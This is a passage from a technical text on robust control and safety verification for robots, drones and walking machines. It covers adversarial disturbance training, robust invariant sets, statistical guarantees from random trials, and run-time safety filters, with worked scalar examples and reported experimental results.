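A simpler way to train for robustness is to draw the disturbances at random, a form of *domain randomisation*. Hsu and colleagues trained a controller with disturbances drawn uniformly from D, and compared it with ISAACS and with a controller trained without disturbances. As they raised the limit on the disturbance, the two controllers trained without ISAACS quickly became less safe. The ISAACS controller trained against the largest disturbances came close to the grid's optimal policy.

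Random pushes tend to cancel out, while an adversary can keep pushing the same way. Suppose the simulator draws d uniformly between −1 and 1, independently at each step. The chance that ten draws in a row all exceed 0.5 is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A controller trained on these draws will almost never meet ten strong gusts in a row from the same side, so training does little to prepare it for them. Drawing one disturbance and holding it for a whole game would cover that case but miss gusts that change direction at the worst moment.

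### Computing the disturbance instead of learning it

If the equations of motion are roughly known, a program can calculate the worst disturbance from the gradient of V, so the adversary doesn't need its own network. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) bases its training method on this.

Suppose the disturbance adds directly to the state's rate of change and its length can be at most 0.5. If the gradient of the value function V is (3, 4), the worst disturbance is (−0.3, −0.4), which points in the direction in which V decreases fastest. If each component can instead be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, the worst disturbance is (−0.5, −0.5). The best action has a similar formula if the action enters the dynamics linearly and has a smooth, convex cost. The method calculates the best action and worst disturbance at many states, simulates their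 effect, and fits a single value network to the results.

Its objective is a discounted total reward rather than a safety margin. The disturbances represent missing forces, imperfect motors, sensor errors and errors of up to 15% in the model's parameters. The formulas for sensor and parameter errors are approximate because they ignore any effect of these errors on how the action enters the dynamics.

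Lutter and colleagues tested the policies on two real pendulums, one hanging from a cart and the other from a rotating arm. The policies had to swing each pendulum upright and balance it. The researchers attached small weights to change the pendulum's effective mass. The robust policy's best runs were nearly identical across the weights, while the runs of standard reinforcement-learning policies, including those trained with random parameters, deteriorated.

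The robust policy did this by reacting more forcefully, which made the rotating arm chatter while it balanced the pendulum. It also did worse when the model was exactly right. In simulation, its average reward for the state of the rotating-arm pendulum was −37.0, compared with −22.3 for the same method without an adversary.

A second version trained on the states that its current policy reached, whereas the successful version trained on states from the whole state space. The second version failed with the same disturbance limits. The adversary always stopped the pendulum from balancing, so the policy never received the reward for holding it upright. When Lutter and colleagues reduced the limits, this version did learn.

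An adversary that is too strong too early can therefore prevent learning, even when a robust policy exists. Hsu and colleagues introduce the adversary gradually. They first train the controller without disturbances, then train the adversary against that fixed controller, and finally train the two together.

### A critic that allows for the policies' response

In ordinary training, each critic update treats the two policies as fixed. But the policies follow the critic's slopes, so changing the critic also changes the policies, and with them the targets that the critic has to match. The MAGICS algorithm of Wang and colleagues takes this into account. It treats the critic as the first mover and works out how both policies would respond to a small change in it. The slope of the critic's error then has three parts:

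total slope = direct effect + effect through the controller + effect through the disturbance

Suppose the critic and a policy each have one parameter, w and v, the critic's error is (w − v)², and the policy always settles at v = w/2. At w = 1, the slope of the error with respect to w is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1 if v is held fixed. If v changes with w, the error is w²/4 and its slope is 0.5. Ordinary training would use the first slope, and MAGICS would use the second.

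The correction requires second derivatives of the networks' objectives, which take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues added it to two standard algorithms, A2C and SAC. A full update takes about 5.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one for A2C and 10.5 times as much for SAC, although an approximation reduces the SAC figure to 1.8.

They prove that training converges with probability one under these assumptions:

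- Training starts close enough to a solution at which the two policies form a strict local minimax point and the critic is locally optimal, given how they respond.
- The gradients change smoothly, and the errors in estimating them average out to zero.
- All the learning rates shrink over time, but slowly enough for training to keep moving.
- The critic's learning rate shrinks faster than the controller's.
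- The disturbance learns faster than the controller, by more than some finite ratio.

The theorem covers the full correction, so it doesn't directly apply to the approximation that takes less computation. Its conclusion is also local, meaning that no small change to the disturbance network at the solution would make it more damaging, but a very different network might still defeat the controller.

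Wang and colleagues tested MAGICS with a simulated pendulum that the controller had to swing up and balance while the adversary applied an opposing torque. They compared it with a version that kept the disturbance's higher learning rate but dropped the critic's correction, and with standard training at equal learning rates. Every controller then played every adversary. The table gives the controllers' win rates for A2C.

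| Controller | Against the MAGICS adversary | Against the adversary trained without the correction | Against the standard adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% | 67.4% | 74.6% |
| Without the correction | 36.4% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Standard | 59.6% | 58.0% | 53.0% |

The MAGICS controller did best against every adversary. The adversary it trained with was the weakest of the three it faced, so testing against that one alone would have overstated its win rate by 11 percentage points. Without the critic's correction, giving the disturbance a higher learning rate produced worse controllers than equal learning rates did.

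The advantage was smaller with SAC, which is generally the stronger algorithm. Against the standard adversary, the controller trained without the correction won 83% of games and the MAGICS controller 81%.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies to keep a real four-legged robot upright while a person pulled on it with a rope. Training in simulation included pulls of up to 50 newtons. The MAGICS policy withstood 25 seconds of pulling that peaked above 120 newtons, while an ISAACS policy fell under a lower peak force. The person pulled by hand, so the two policies did not face identical forces, and a more systematic test could find a larger or smaller difference.

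### Pricing the disturbance on a quadrotor

Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, combine adversarial training with the disturbance penalty of H-infinity control. The adversary maximises the controller's cost minus η²|d|², where η² plays the same role as γ² in the linear-quadratic game. The algorithm adjusts η during training, raising it when the estimated total of this objective is above zero and lowering it when the total is below zero.

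A total of zero or less would give the H-infinity guarantee for a linear system with the exact worst disturbance. With a learned adversary, the bound holds only for the disturbances that adversary produces, and a better one might achieve a higher ratio of cost to disturbance energy.

Lee and Lee tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that followed three paths in random wind. In winds of up to 20 metres per second, the drone's average distance from the target was about 0.22 metres, compared with about 0.36 metres for the most accurate of four standard methods. In winds of up to 5 metres per second, that standard method was slightly more accurate than theirs.

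The comparison favours the adversarial method. Lee and Lee trained the standard methods only with disturbances of up to 5 metres per second, because those methods learned nothing useful under stronger ones. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can succeed where training with random disturbances at full strength fails. Every test used random wind, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness to the worst wind.

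### Staying safe while pursuing a goal

The disturbance that most threatens safety may differ from the one that most reduces the reward. For example, a gust from behind could push a delivery drone towards a wall while helping it arrive early. Li and colleagues therefore train two adversaries, one that attacks safety and one that attacks the reward. They also train two controllers. The first only keeps the system safe, and its critic determines which actions the second may take to increase the reward. In states where safety is already lost, the second controller acts to limit the safety violation instead of pursuing the reward.

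An idealised version of the method, with finitely many states and inputs, provably converges to the best safe policy. In the paper's three simulated tests, only this method and a variant without the reward adversary stayed safe throughout. But both adversaries in these tests came from the method's own training, so its controller had already trained against them.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, separate the two goals more completely, for four-legged robots that compete with each other. In their main game, two robots start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres long and race to cross each other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Training has two stages:

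1. MAGICS trains a safety policy and critic for each robot against an opponent whose only aim is to make it fail.
2. A second policy learns to win, with a safety filter built from the first stage correcting its actions. In about a third of the parallel simulations, it plays against earlier versions of the policies.

In the simulated tournament, this method won 76.5% of its games, compared with 56.0% for the best of eight alternatives. It avoided safety violations in 90.0% of games. Adding the same filter to the alternatives after training raised their safety by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by no more than 7 points. In a second game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training cut the best alternative's win rate from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions, so the filter often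 interrupts it.

They also prove that, with perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is an equilibrium among all safe policies, so filtering does not put a player at a disadvantage if both players are committed to staying safe. The learned filters were imperfect, since about one game in ten still included a violation.

On a real robot, the policy achieved its goal against a human opponent in 7 of 10 trials as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. The best alternative succeeded in 5 and 6, respectively. The test is valuable because the person moved in ways the robot had not encountered in training, but ten trials per role are too few to establish such a small difference.

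### Interpreting a learned attack

When a learned adversary defeats a controller, it produces a starting state and a list of disturbances. Anyone can replay these in the simulator to confirm that every disturbance lies in D and that the system enters the failure set. Regardless of how the adversary found the attack, it proves that this controller is not robust from that state, at least in the simulator, although a better controller might still survive.

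A controller may still be vulnerable when the adversary fails to find an attack. The smallest margin the adversary achieves is only an upper limit on the true worst-case margin, because another disturbance may do more damage. Playing more games against the same adversary doesn't remove this uncertainty. If a controller survives 400 games from random starting states, we can be 95% confident that it would lose fewer than 0.75% of such games, but this bound applies only to that adversary and that way of choosing starting states.

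Beating the adversary from training is the weakest evidence that a controller is robust, because the controller was trained to beat that adversary. A better test is to freeze the controller and train several new adversaries against it from different random starts. Adversaries from other methods also help, as the pendulum tournament showed.

Wu and colleagues use a test of this kind to estimate how far a determined opponent could exploit each policy. They take the opponent that does best against the policy and calculate that opponent's wins minus its losses, as a share of all games. This share was 0.11 for their method and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the alternatives. The true figures could be higher, because the opponents were the nine methods' own policies and none had trained specifically to beat the finished policy.

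No collection of opponents covers every disturbance in D. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the learned controller but don't rely on the learned adversary for safety. Before the car acts, their program calculates a region that contains every state the disturbances in D could produce, and checks that the region contains no failure states.

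## When a robust action is guaranteed to remain safe

Checking every state that D could produce over the next few seconds rules out failure only for those seconds. To guarantee safety permanently, there must be a set of safe states that the system can always stay in.

### The invariance theorem

Let S be a set of states that contains no failure state. Suppose that for every x in S there is an action u such that f(x, u, d) is in S for every d in D. Then S is a robust controlled invariant set. If the system starts in S and the controller always chooses such an action, the system never fails.

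The proof is by induction. The first state is in S. Whenever the current state is in S, the chosen action keeps the next state in S for every disturbance in D. Every later state is therefore in S, which contains no failure states.

In the earlier system x_next = 1.5x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 0.2 and failure beyond 3, the interval from −1.6 to 1.6 is such a set. Every smaller interval from −r to r is also invariant if r is at least 0.2.

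The theorem doesn't require probabilities, a saddle point, or an optimal action. A planner can choose actions for speed or comfort as long as each one keeps every possible next state in S. The disturbance may depend on the current action or on everything that has happened so far, because the proof assumes only that it lies in D.

In continuous time, the state can leave a closed set only by crossing its boundary. Fisac and colleagues point out that the controller can therefore take any action in the interior, provided it takes a safe action at the boundary. In discrete time, the state can jump from the interior to outside the set in one step. In the scalar system, 1.5 is inside the safe interval, but an action of 0 can take the state to 2.45, outside it. The controller therefore has to apply the test at every state.

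### Starting inside the set, with a disturbance inside D

Suppose the scalar system starts at 1.7, with a seemingly comfortable margin of 1.3. Even with full control, the worst disturbance increases its distance beyond 1.6 by half at every step, so the system fails on the seventh step.

A disturbance outside D can have the same effect. At x = 1.6, full control and a disturbance of 0.25 lead to x = 1.65. That disturbance exceeds the limit by only 0.05 and happens only once, but disturbances within D can then force a failure nine steps later. At x = 0, the same disturbance would have done no harm.

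Fisac and colleagues prove a continuous-time result that uses this difference. The bound on the disturbance has to be correct only on one level set of V, for example at all the states where V = 0.3, and can be wrong everywhere else. V can't fall below 0.3 without the state crossing that level set, and the safe policy prevents the crossing. However, it is hard to know in advance which level set to trust. In their fan experiment, the fan stood on the ground and its effect grew as the drone descended, so the bound failed near the floor, where it mattered most.

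An error in f can also invalidate the safety guarantee. If the true growth factor in the scalar system is 1.6 instead of 1.5, the safe half-width is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. States between 1.33 and 1.6 are then unsafe, although the planner's calculation classifies them as safe. A designer who suspects such an error can count it as part of d, which requires a larger D.

### Knowing the state

The test requires the system's true current state. Suppose the scalar system is at 1.6 but the sensor reads 1.5. An action of −0.85 would pass the test at 1.5, but from 1.6 it can lead to 1.75, which is outside the safe set.

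If the sensor error never exceeds 0.1, the controller can choose an action that works for every safe state within 0.1 of the reading. For a reading of 1.5, only the action −1 works. Such an action always exists in this system, so the safe set stays the same, but the controller has fewer actions to choose from. With larger errors, there may be no such action. If the error can be as large as 1, a reading of 0 could mean a state of −1, which requires an action of at least 0.1, or a state of 1, which requires an action of at most −0.1, so no single action works for both.

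Kerrigan and Maciejowski, Leeman et al., Hsu et al., and Fisac et al. all assume that the controller can measure the full state. Fisac et al. measured their drone's state with a laboratory motion-capture system, which a drone outdoors would not have.

### Failures between control updates

A planner that works in time steps usually checks the limits only at those steps. Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) show in *On Sampling Time and Invariance* that this can be misleading. In their example, a point moves along a line. Its position and speed must both stay between −10 and 10, and its acceleration can be at most 10 in either direction. The maximal invariant set is larger for a controller that acts every 1.5 seconds than for one that acts every 0.5 seconds, which misleadingly suggests that slower control is safer.

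A single starting state shows the error. In metres and seconds, suppose the point is at 9, moving at a speed of 6 towards the limit at 10. Braking at 8 for 1.5 seconds returns it to 9, now moving away from the limit at 6. Decelerating at 4 then brings it to rest at 4.5, where it can stay. Every check passes, but halfway through the first interval the point was at 11.25, past the limit. No controller could have kept it within the limit, because even full braking needs 1.8 metres to stop it and only 1 metre was available.

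Schutz and colleagues address this by dividing each interval into several short steps, holding the action constant throughout the interval, and requiring the limits to be met at every short step. Holding the action for longer can then only shrink the invariant set. A robust version adds a bounded error that grows until the next measurement. This error must also cover the motion between the short steps to guarantee that the limits are met at every instant.

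Another remedy is to add a buffer to the condition checked at each sample. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves that a large enough buffer keeps the system safe at all times. The point on the line moves at most 10 metres per second, so between two checks 0.1 seconds apart it can go at most 0.5 metres beyond the farther of the two checked positions. A buffer of 0.5 metres is therefore enough, which means keeping every checked position within 9.5 metres.

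### A weak controller and a weak adversary

A program rarely finds the best action and the worst disturbance exactly. Errors in the two searches have opposite effects. Let J(u, d) be the smallest margin on a journey when the controller uses policy u and the disturbance uses policy d. For any particular policies u₁ and d₁,

min over d of J(u₁, d) ≤ max over u of [ min over d of J(u, d) ] ≤ max over u of J(u, d₁)

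The middle quantity is the true value V. A weak controller gives the left side, which is too low, and a weak adversary gives the right side, which is too high. The table shows the effect on the scalar system.

| Search result | Strongest control | Strongest disturbance | Computed safe half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exact | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Weak controller | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Weak adversary | 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

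The weak controller makes the planner reject the states between 1.2 and 1.6, which leaves it somewhat less freedom, while the weak adversary makes it accept the states between 1.6 and 1.8, from which a disturbance in D can force a failure.

The two errors can also mask each other. A search that finds a control of 0.8 and a disturbance of 0.1 gives a half-width of 1.4, which seems cautious because it is smaller than the true 1.6. But a controller that never uses more than 0.8 is safe only up to 1.2.

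This asymmetry is why Hsu and colleagues' check keeps the learned controller but replaces the learned adversary with a region of all possible states. If this region is too large, the check is overly cautious, as it would be with an adversary that is too strong. The multiplier bounds in robust differential dynamic programming also err toward caution when their conditions hold.

However, the region must be large enough to account for linearisation error. In Hsu and colleagues' proof, the region includes a bound on this error at each step. In their experiment, they instead enlarged the disturbance limits by 5%, so the proof covers the experiment only if that increase was enough to account for the error.

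A trained adversary can support only a weaker, local guarantee. Oh and colleagues show that if their disturbance network is locally optimal, an action that passes the test against it also passes against every network with sufficiently similar parameters. They recommend verifying learned controllers separately.

### What an error in the value function costs

Suppose a learned value function V̂ is never wrong by more than ε. The fallback action û is the one with the best worst-case value according to V̂. To find out how much true value it can lose, let W(u) be the lowest value of V that any disturbance in D can produce at the next state after action u, and let Ŵ(u) be the same quantity for V̂. These also differ by at most ε. If u* is the truly best action, then

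W(û) ≥ Ŵ(û) − ε ≥ Ŵ(u*) − ε ≥ W(u*) − 2ε ≥ V(x) − 2ε

The first and third steps use the error bound. The second holds because û maximises Ŵ, and the last follows from the Isaacs equation. The fallback action can therefore lose up to 2ε of true value at every time step, ε because V̂ may overestimate the value of û and another ε because it may underestimate the value of u*.

If the true value is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, the value after k steps is at least 0.5 − 0.1k. This lower bound reaches zero at k = 5, so the guarantee lasts only five steps. If 0.5 is the learned value, the true value may be as low as 0.45, and the guarantee lasts only four steps.

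An imperfect search for the disturbance shortens the guarantee further. If the search can miss 0.05 of damage, the loss per step rises to 0.15, and a true value of 0.5 guarantees three steps. If the search for the action falls short by 0.05, the loss per step rises by the same amount. The value the planner computes for its chosen action reflects this shortfall but not the missed damage.

These are worst-case figures. A real system would usually stay safe much longer, because the worst case occurs only if the errors point the wrong way at every step. Still, a small error in V̂ does not by itself guarantee that the system will stay safe forever.

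The controller could accept only actions for which Ŵ(u) is at least ε, which guarantees that the next state is in the true safe set. But if the true value at that state is zero, V̂ may give every action available there a value below ε, leaving the controller with no acceptable action.

### Plans that can always be renewed

A planner is *recursively feasible* if finding a plan at one step guarantees that a plan exists at the next, whatever disturbance in D occurs. Leeman and colleagues warn that losing feasibility at any step can lead to a safety violation.

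In the scalar system, for example, a planner that looks three steps ahead and requires only |x| ≤ 3 accepts any state up to 2.01. At x = 2 it finds a plan and applies full control. The worst disturbance then moves the state to 2.2, where no three-step plan exists. The disturbance can now force the state past 3, even though it is still 0.8 below that limit.

The usual solution is to make the plan's target set a *terminal set*, which is a robust controlled invariant set with no failure states and a known rule that keeps the system inside it. After the first action, the rest of the old plan still leads into the terminal set, because it was valid for every disturbance, including the one that occurred. Adding one step of that set's rule gives a new plan of full length. A plan therefore exists at every later step, and the system never fails.

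If the solver runs out of time before it finds the new plan, the controller can finish the old plan and then follow the terminal rule for as long as necessary.

The argument works only if the plans are made of feedback rules. The terminal rule depends on the state at the end of the horizon, which is unknown when the plan is made, so a fixed list of actions generally can't include that rule. A controller that plans with fixed lists can still finish its old list and switch to the terminal rule, but it may not find a new list at the next step.

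According to Kerrigan and Maciejowski, early methods for this problem, which date from the 1960s, could steer a system into a target set but not keep it there. Later researchers solved this by requiring the target set to be robustly invariant.

The choice of terminal set affects how many states the planner accepts. In the scalar system, the rule u = −1.5x cancels the drift and leaves only the latest disturbance. The smallest invariant interval under this rule is |x| ≤ 0.2. The largest is |x| ≤ 0.67, because beyond that the rule requires more control than is available.

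| Required end of a three-step plan | States the planner accepts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Only \|x\| ≤ 3 | \|x\| ≤ 2.01 | Three steps |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.2 | \|x\| ≤ 1.19 | Permanent |
| \|x\| ≤ 0.67 | \|x\| ≤ 1.32 | Permanent |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.6 | \|x\| ≤ 1.6 | Permanent |

Kerrigan and Maciejowski likewise note that the smallest invariant set can leave the planner with few acceptable starting states and that the largest one helps. A longer horizon also helps, unless the terminal set is already the maximal robust safe set. In that case, looking further ahead adds no safe states, and a one-step plan is enough.

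Nonlinear systems complicate the renewal argument. After a disturbance, the measured state is no longer on the nominal path. Planning a new path from that state would change the linearised dynamics on which the old reactions were based, so the old plan might no longer be feasible. Leeman and colleagues allow the nominal path to start somewhere other than the measured state and track the difference separately, which keeps the rest of the old path available. Their terminal set must also remain invariant when the linearisation error is added to the disturbance.

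Hsu and colleagues prove that if their check of a proposed action and H fallback steps succeeds, the system is safe for H + 1 steps. Each later success renews the guarantee for H + 1 steps from that point, so it ends if the checks stop succeeding. The guarantee is permanent if, within the checked period, every possible state also reaches a terminal set that is robust controlled invariant.

### Guarantees from random trials

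All these guarantees are certain if their conditions hold. For a learned controller with many state variables, the conditions may be infeasible to verify, and a statistical guarantee is often the practical alternative. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) gives two ways to obtain one.

They start with a learned value function and its policy, and take all states with a learned value of at least δ as a candidate safe set. In principle, δ could be set just above the highest learned value of any state from which the policy fails, and the whole set would be safe. Finding that state requires a global search, so they use random trials:

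1. Draw N states independently at random from the candidate set.
2. Simulate the learned policy from each one.
3. Count the number of failures, k.

The first method uses *scenario optimisation*, which bounds the chance that a solution based on random samples will fail on a new one. Choose a failure rate p and a small number α such that

sum from i = 0 to k of [ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ] ≤ α

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials from N. Then, with confidence at least 1 − α, a state drawn at random from the set is unsafe with probability at most p. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in N trials if the true failure rate is p.

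With no failures, the condition is simply (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ α. For p = 1% and α = 10⁻⁶,

N ≥ ln(10⁻⁶) / ln(0.99) = 1,374.6

so 1,375 safe trials are enough. If the true failure rate were above 1%, a run of 1,375 safe trials would have a chance of less than one in a million. If one trial fails, the same conclusion requires 1,661 trials. For a failure rate of 0.1% with no failures, it takes 13,809.

A failure rate of 1% per journey may still be far too high, because it gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 independent journeys. The invariance theorem's guarantee does not weaken with repeated use.

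Lin and Bansal's second method is *conformal prediction*, which compares a new trial with past ones. If 1,375 past trials and one new trial all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the lowest margin. Averaged over all the samples one might draw, the chance that the new trial will be the only failure is therefore at most 1 in 1,376, or about 0.07%. When Lin and Bansal use the conformal method to calculate the confidence for a particular sample, they get the same formula as before. They also prove that, in general, the common form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation.

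The main example simulates three cars that must avoid each other, with nine state variables in total. In one candidate set, 731 of 3,684,118 trials failed, so with 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

The earlier method accepted only sets in which no trial failed, so a few errors in the network could rule out a large region. Allowing some failures lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% but made the verified set about 45% larger. Retraining the network on the simulated results can enlarge the set further. For a rocket landing among no-go zones, the original network gave no set that met a 99.99% target, while the retrained network gave a sizeable one.

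Each value of δ that a designer tests is another chance to draw a misleading sample. After 100 tests, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion can be as high as 100α. Lin and Bansal use α = 10⁻¹⁶, which makes this chance negligible.

### What the trials cover

Lin and Bansal simulate without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Trials that include a disturbance policy cover only that policy, as do tests against a learned adversary. For example, *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) verifies its controllers with randomly drawn starting states and disturbance sequences.

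Tests with random disturbances can miss a serious weakness. Suppose a controller fails only when ten strong gusts in a row come from the same side, the one-in-a-million run described earlier. If each trial has ten random gusts, the controller has a 99.9% chance of passing all 1,375 trials. The conclusion that it fails in at most 1% of random winds would be correct, but an adversary choosing the gusts could make it fail every time.

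Sets that predict where the system will go have the same limitation. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set can contain a new trajectory with the required probability without being close to the full reachable set. For example, the sum of ten gusts drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 lies between −5 and 5 more than 99% of the time, but the worst case is 10.

On a small system, a tester can hold the controller fixed and calculate its worst disturbance on a grid, as Oh and colleagues did for their pendulum. Random trials then need to cover only the starting states.

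The measured failure rate also depends on how those starting states are distributed. If 1% of a supposedly safe set is unsafe and a delivery drone spends a fifth of its time in that 1%, uniform sampling gives a failure rate of 1%, while actual use might give 20%. If no region is more than c times as likely in actual use as in the trials, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the trials.

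Errors in the simulator's model also matter. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound a learned model's errors at each time step, then combines this bound with the uncertainty from random starting states and a finite number of trials.

Changing the controller can also invalidate the result. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) states that its basic guarantee applies to the distribution produced by the starting states and the policy used to collect the data. A different policy leads to different trajectories. The problem arises even when a designer uses the trials to make a controller safer. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), conformal prediction adjusts the threshold at which a learned safety controller takes over. The new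 threshold changes which states the system visits, so the method verifies the system again with that threshold.

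## Checking actions at run time: safety filters

The invariance theorem permits any action that keeps every possible next state in the safe set, whichever planner proposes it. A *safety filter* can therefore work with any *task policy*, such as a learned controller, a conventional planner or a human driver. The filter checks each proposed action just before the machine carries it out, and changes or replaces the action only if it fails the check.

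The table shows four designs.

| Filter | What it needs at run time | Test of the proposed action | Response if the action fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value switch | A value function and a fallback policy | The worst next value is at least zero | The fallback policy acts |
| Gameplay | A simulator, a learned controller and a learned adversary | The controller wins a simulated match after the action | The learned controller acts |
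| Reachable set | The equations of motion, D and a learned controller | No disturbance in D can cause a failure within the horizon | The last plan that passed continues |
| Barrier | A value function and an optimiser | The worst next value is not too far below the present one | The closest action that passes |

The scalar system x_next = 1.5x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.2, can illustrate all four. Suppose failure now begins beyond |x| = 1.6, the edge of the safe set. For |x| ≥ 0.2, the value is then V(x) = 1.6 − |x|, which falls smoothly to zero at that edge. For |x| below 0.2, the value stays at 1.4 because a disturbance can always push the state out to |x| = 0.2.

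### Switching at the edge of the safe set

The value switch applies the task action if

minimum over d in D of V(f(x, u_task, d)) ≥ 0

and otherwise applies the action with the best worst-case value. At x = 0.9, a task action of 0 leads to 1.55 at most, so it passes. At x = 0.95 it could lead to 1.625, so the filter replaces it with −1.

With the exact value function, this filter is as permissive as a safe filter can be, because it rejects an action only if some disturbance could then take the state out of the maximal robust safe set. Seo and Bajcsy use the same rule inside their learned world model. The four-legged robot that Wang and colleagues pulled with a rope also used a value-based filter.

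A learned value function can be wrong near the edge of the safe set, where the filter's switch depends on it most. An error there can make the filter act too late.

### Simulating a match before acting

A gameplay filter relies less on the learned value. It starts a simulation at the current state, applies the task action for one step, and then lets the learned controller play against the learned adversary. If the controller loses, the filter rejects the task action and uses the controller's action instead.

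*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the simulator is accurate, a simulated failure proves the danger is real, because the match uses the robot's own fallback controller and only disturbances in D. A low score from a learned critic does not prove that the danger is real.

A simulated win proves much less, because the simulated adversary may be weaker than the real disturbance. If the adversary in the scalar system has learned to push with only 0.1, it moves the state from 0.95 to 1.525 after a task action of 0. The controller recovers, so the filter accepts the action, but a real disturbance of 0.2 would have caused immediate failure.

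The length of the match matters too, because a filter that only checks for failures during the match can miss one just after it ends. Nguyen and colleagues therefore count a match as a win only if the robot reaches a terminal set, here a range of stable stances. In their simulations of a walking robot, this filter prevented every failure even when the match lasted only 10 steps. With short matches, a filter that only checked for failures did worse than no filter. Requiring a stable stance makes the filter overcautious when matches are short, because the robot may not have time to reach one, but longer matches reduce unnecessary interventions.

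### Bounding every disturbance

The reachable-set filter of Hsu and colleagues keeps the learned controller but replaces the adversary with a region that covers every disturbance in D. For each proposed action, it does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action and then H steps of the learned controller, with no disturbance. This gives a nominal path.
2. It linearises the dynamics around that path and calculates feedback gains that pull the system back towards it. The learned controller might not do this reliably by itself.
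3. It calculates a region of possible deviations for each step. Each region comes from the one before, by applying the linearised dynamics and then adding every possible disturbance and a bound on the linearisation error.
4. It accepts the action if no region around the path touches the failure set and the feedback never needs more control than the machine has.

When an action passes, the filter stores the path and its gains. If a later action fails the test, the machine follows the stored plan, which the filter has already checked against all of D. If the plan runs out before another action passes, the learned controller takes over without a guarantee.

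Simple shapes and generous error bounds usually make the regions larger than necessary, so the filter rejects some actions that are safe.

### Three filters on one car

Hsu and colleagues compared these filters on their simulated car, disturbing the rate of change of each of its five state variables by up to 0.1. The task policy was a trajectory optimiser that penalised coming close to a constraint. The attacker applied the worst disturbance from the grid solution, so the result did not depend on the strength of a learned adversary.

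The tests began from 395 states chosen so that the task policy alone would break a constraint and the learned controller alone would not. The percentages are averages over three training runs.

| Filter | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Learned value, switching at zero | 94% |
| Learned value, switching at 0.05 | 100% |
| Simulated match against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Bound on every disturbance, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

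The learned controller could have saved the car from every one of these starts. The 6% of failures under the first filter therefore happened because the filter let the task policy continue for too long. Because the test used only such starts, it does not measure how the filters behave from states where the learned controller is too weak to save the car.

Raising the switching threshold to 0.05 removed all the observed failures with almost no extra computation. But Hsu and colleagues had to tune that number by hand, which is difficult before a real system is in use. In a system with 36 state variables, there is no grid solution to check the threshold against. The reachable-set filter doesn't need this tuning, and its safety guarantee holds whenever its error bounds are correct.

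The reachable-set filter's guarantee comes with more interventions. It stepped in about as often as the hand-tuned switch, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it made five times as many overrides as a filter that used the exact value function. The simulated match stepped in about as often as the exact filter.

How often a filter intervenes also depends on the limit it assumes on the disturbance. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) sets a budget for the total disturbance effort over a whole run instead of limiting the disturbance's strength at each moment. In its experiments, filters that assumed larger limits at each moment were safer but intervened more. The filter with a total budget was as safe as the safest of these and intervened less. Its guarantee holds only while the disturbances stay within the budget, so it suits occasional shocks better than continuous wind.

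A comparison of safety filters needs to measure both how safe each filter is and how much it interferes with the task policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three methods that rely on a backup policy and compares the sets of states in which each leaves the task policy's actions unchanged.

### Two walking robots

Nguyen and colleagues tested the gameplay filter on two real four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. The simulated model has 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. During training, the adversary could apply a force of up to 50 newtons anywhere on the torso, and a fall was recorded if any part other than the feet touched the ground.

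In the first experiment, a person pulled on the walking S40 with a rope. In the second, the robot crossed an area with a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds, the higher one 15 centimetres tall. The robot had been trained only on flat ground. The learned-value filter in the table uses a threshold that the researchers chose after trying several.

| S40 | Gameplay filter | Learned-value filter | No filter |
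|---|---|---|---|
| Rope runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Individual pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Lowest peak force in a failed run | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Rough-ground runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to cross rough ground safely | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

With the gameplay filter, every fall in the rope test involved a force above the 50-newton limit. The robot was also much safer on the rough ground with the filter, but it took two and a half times as long to cross as in the successful runs without one.

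In tests where a person pulled the Go2 with a rope, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs. It failed only at forces above 104 newtons and once withstood 215. Without the filter, the simple task policy fell in all ten runs. The manufacturer's own walking controller, which has no such filter, stayed up in 7 of 10. The filter therefore made a poor walking policy about as robust as a well-engineered controller, but showed no clear advantage over one. The forces also varied between runs because the person applied them by hand.

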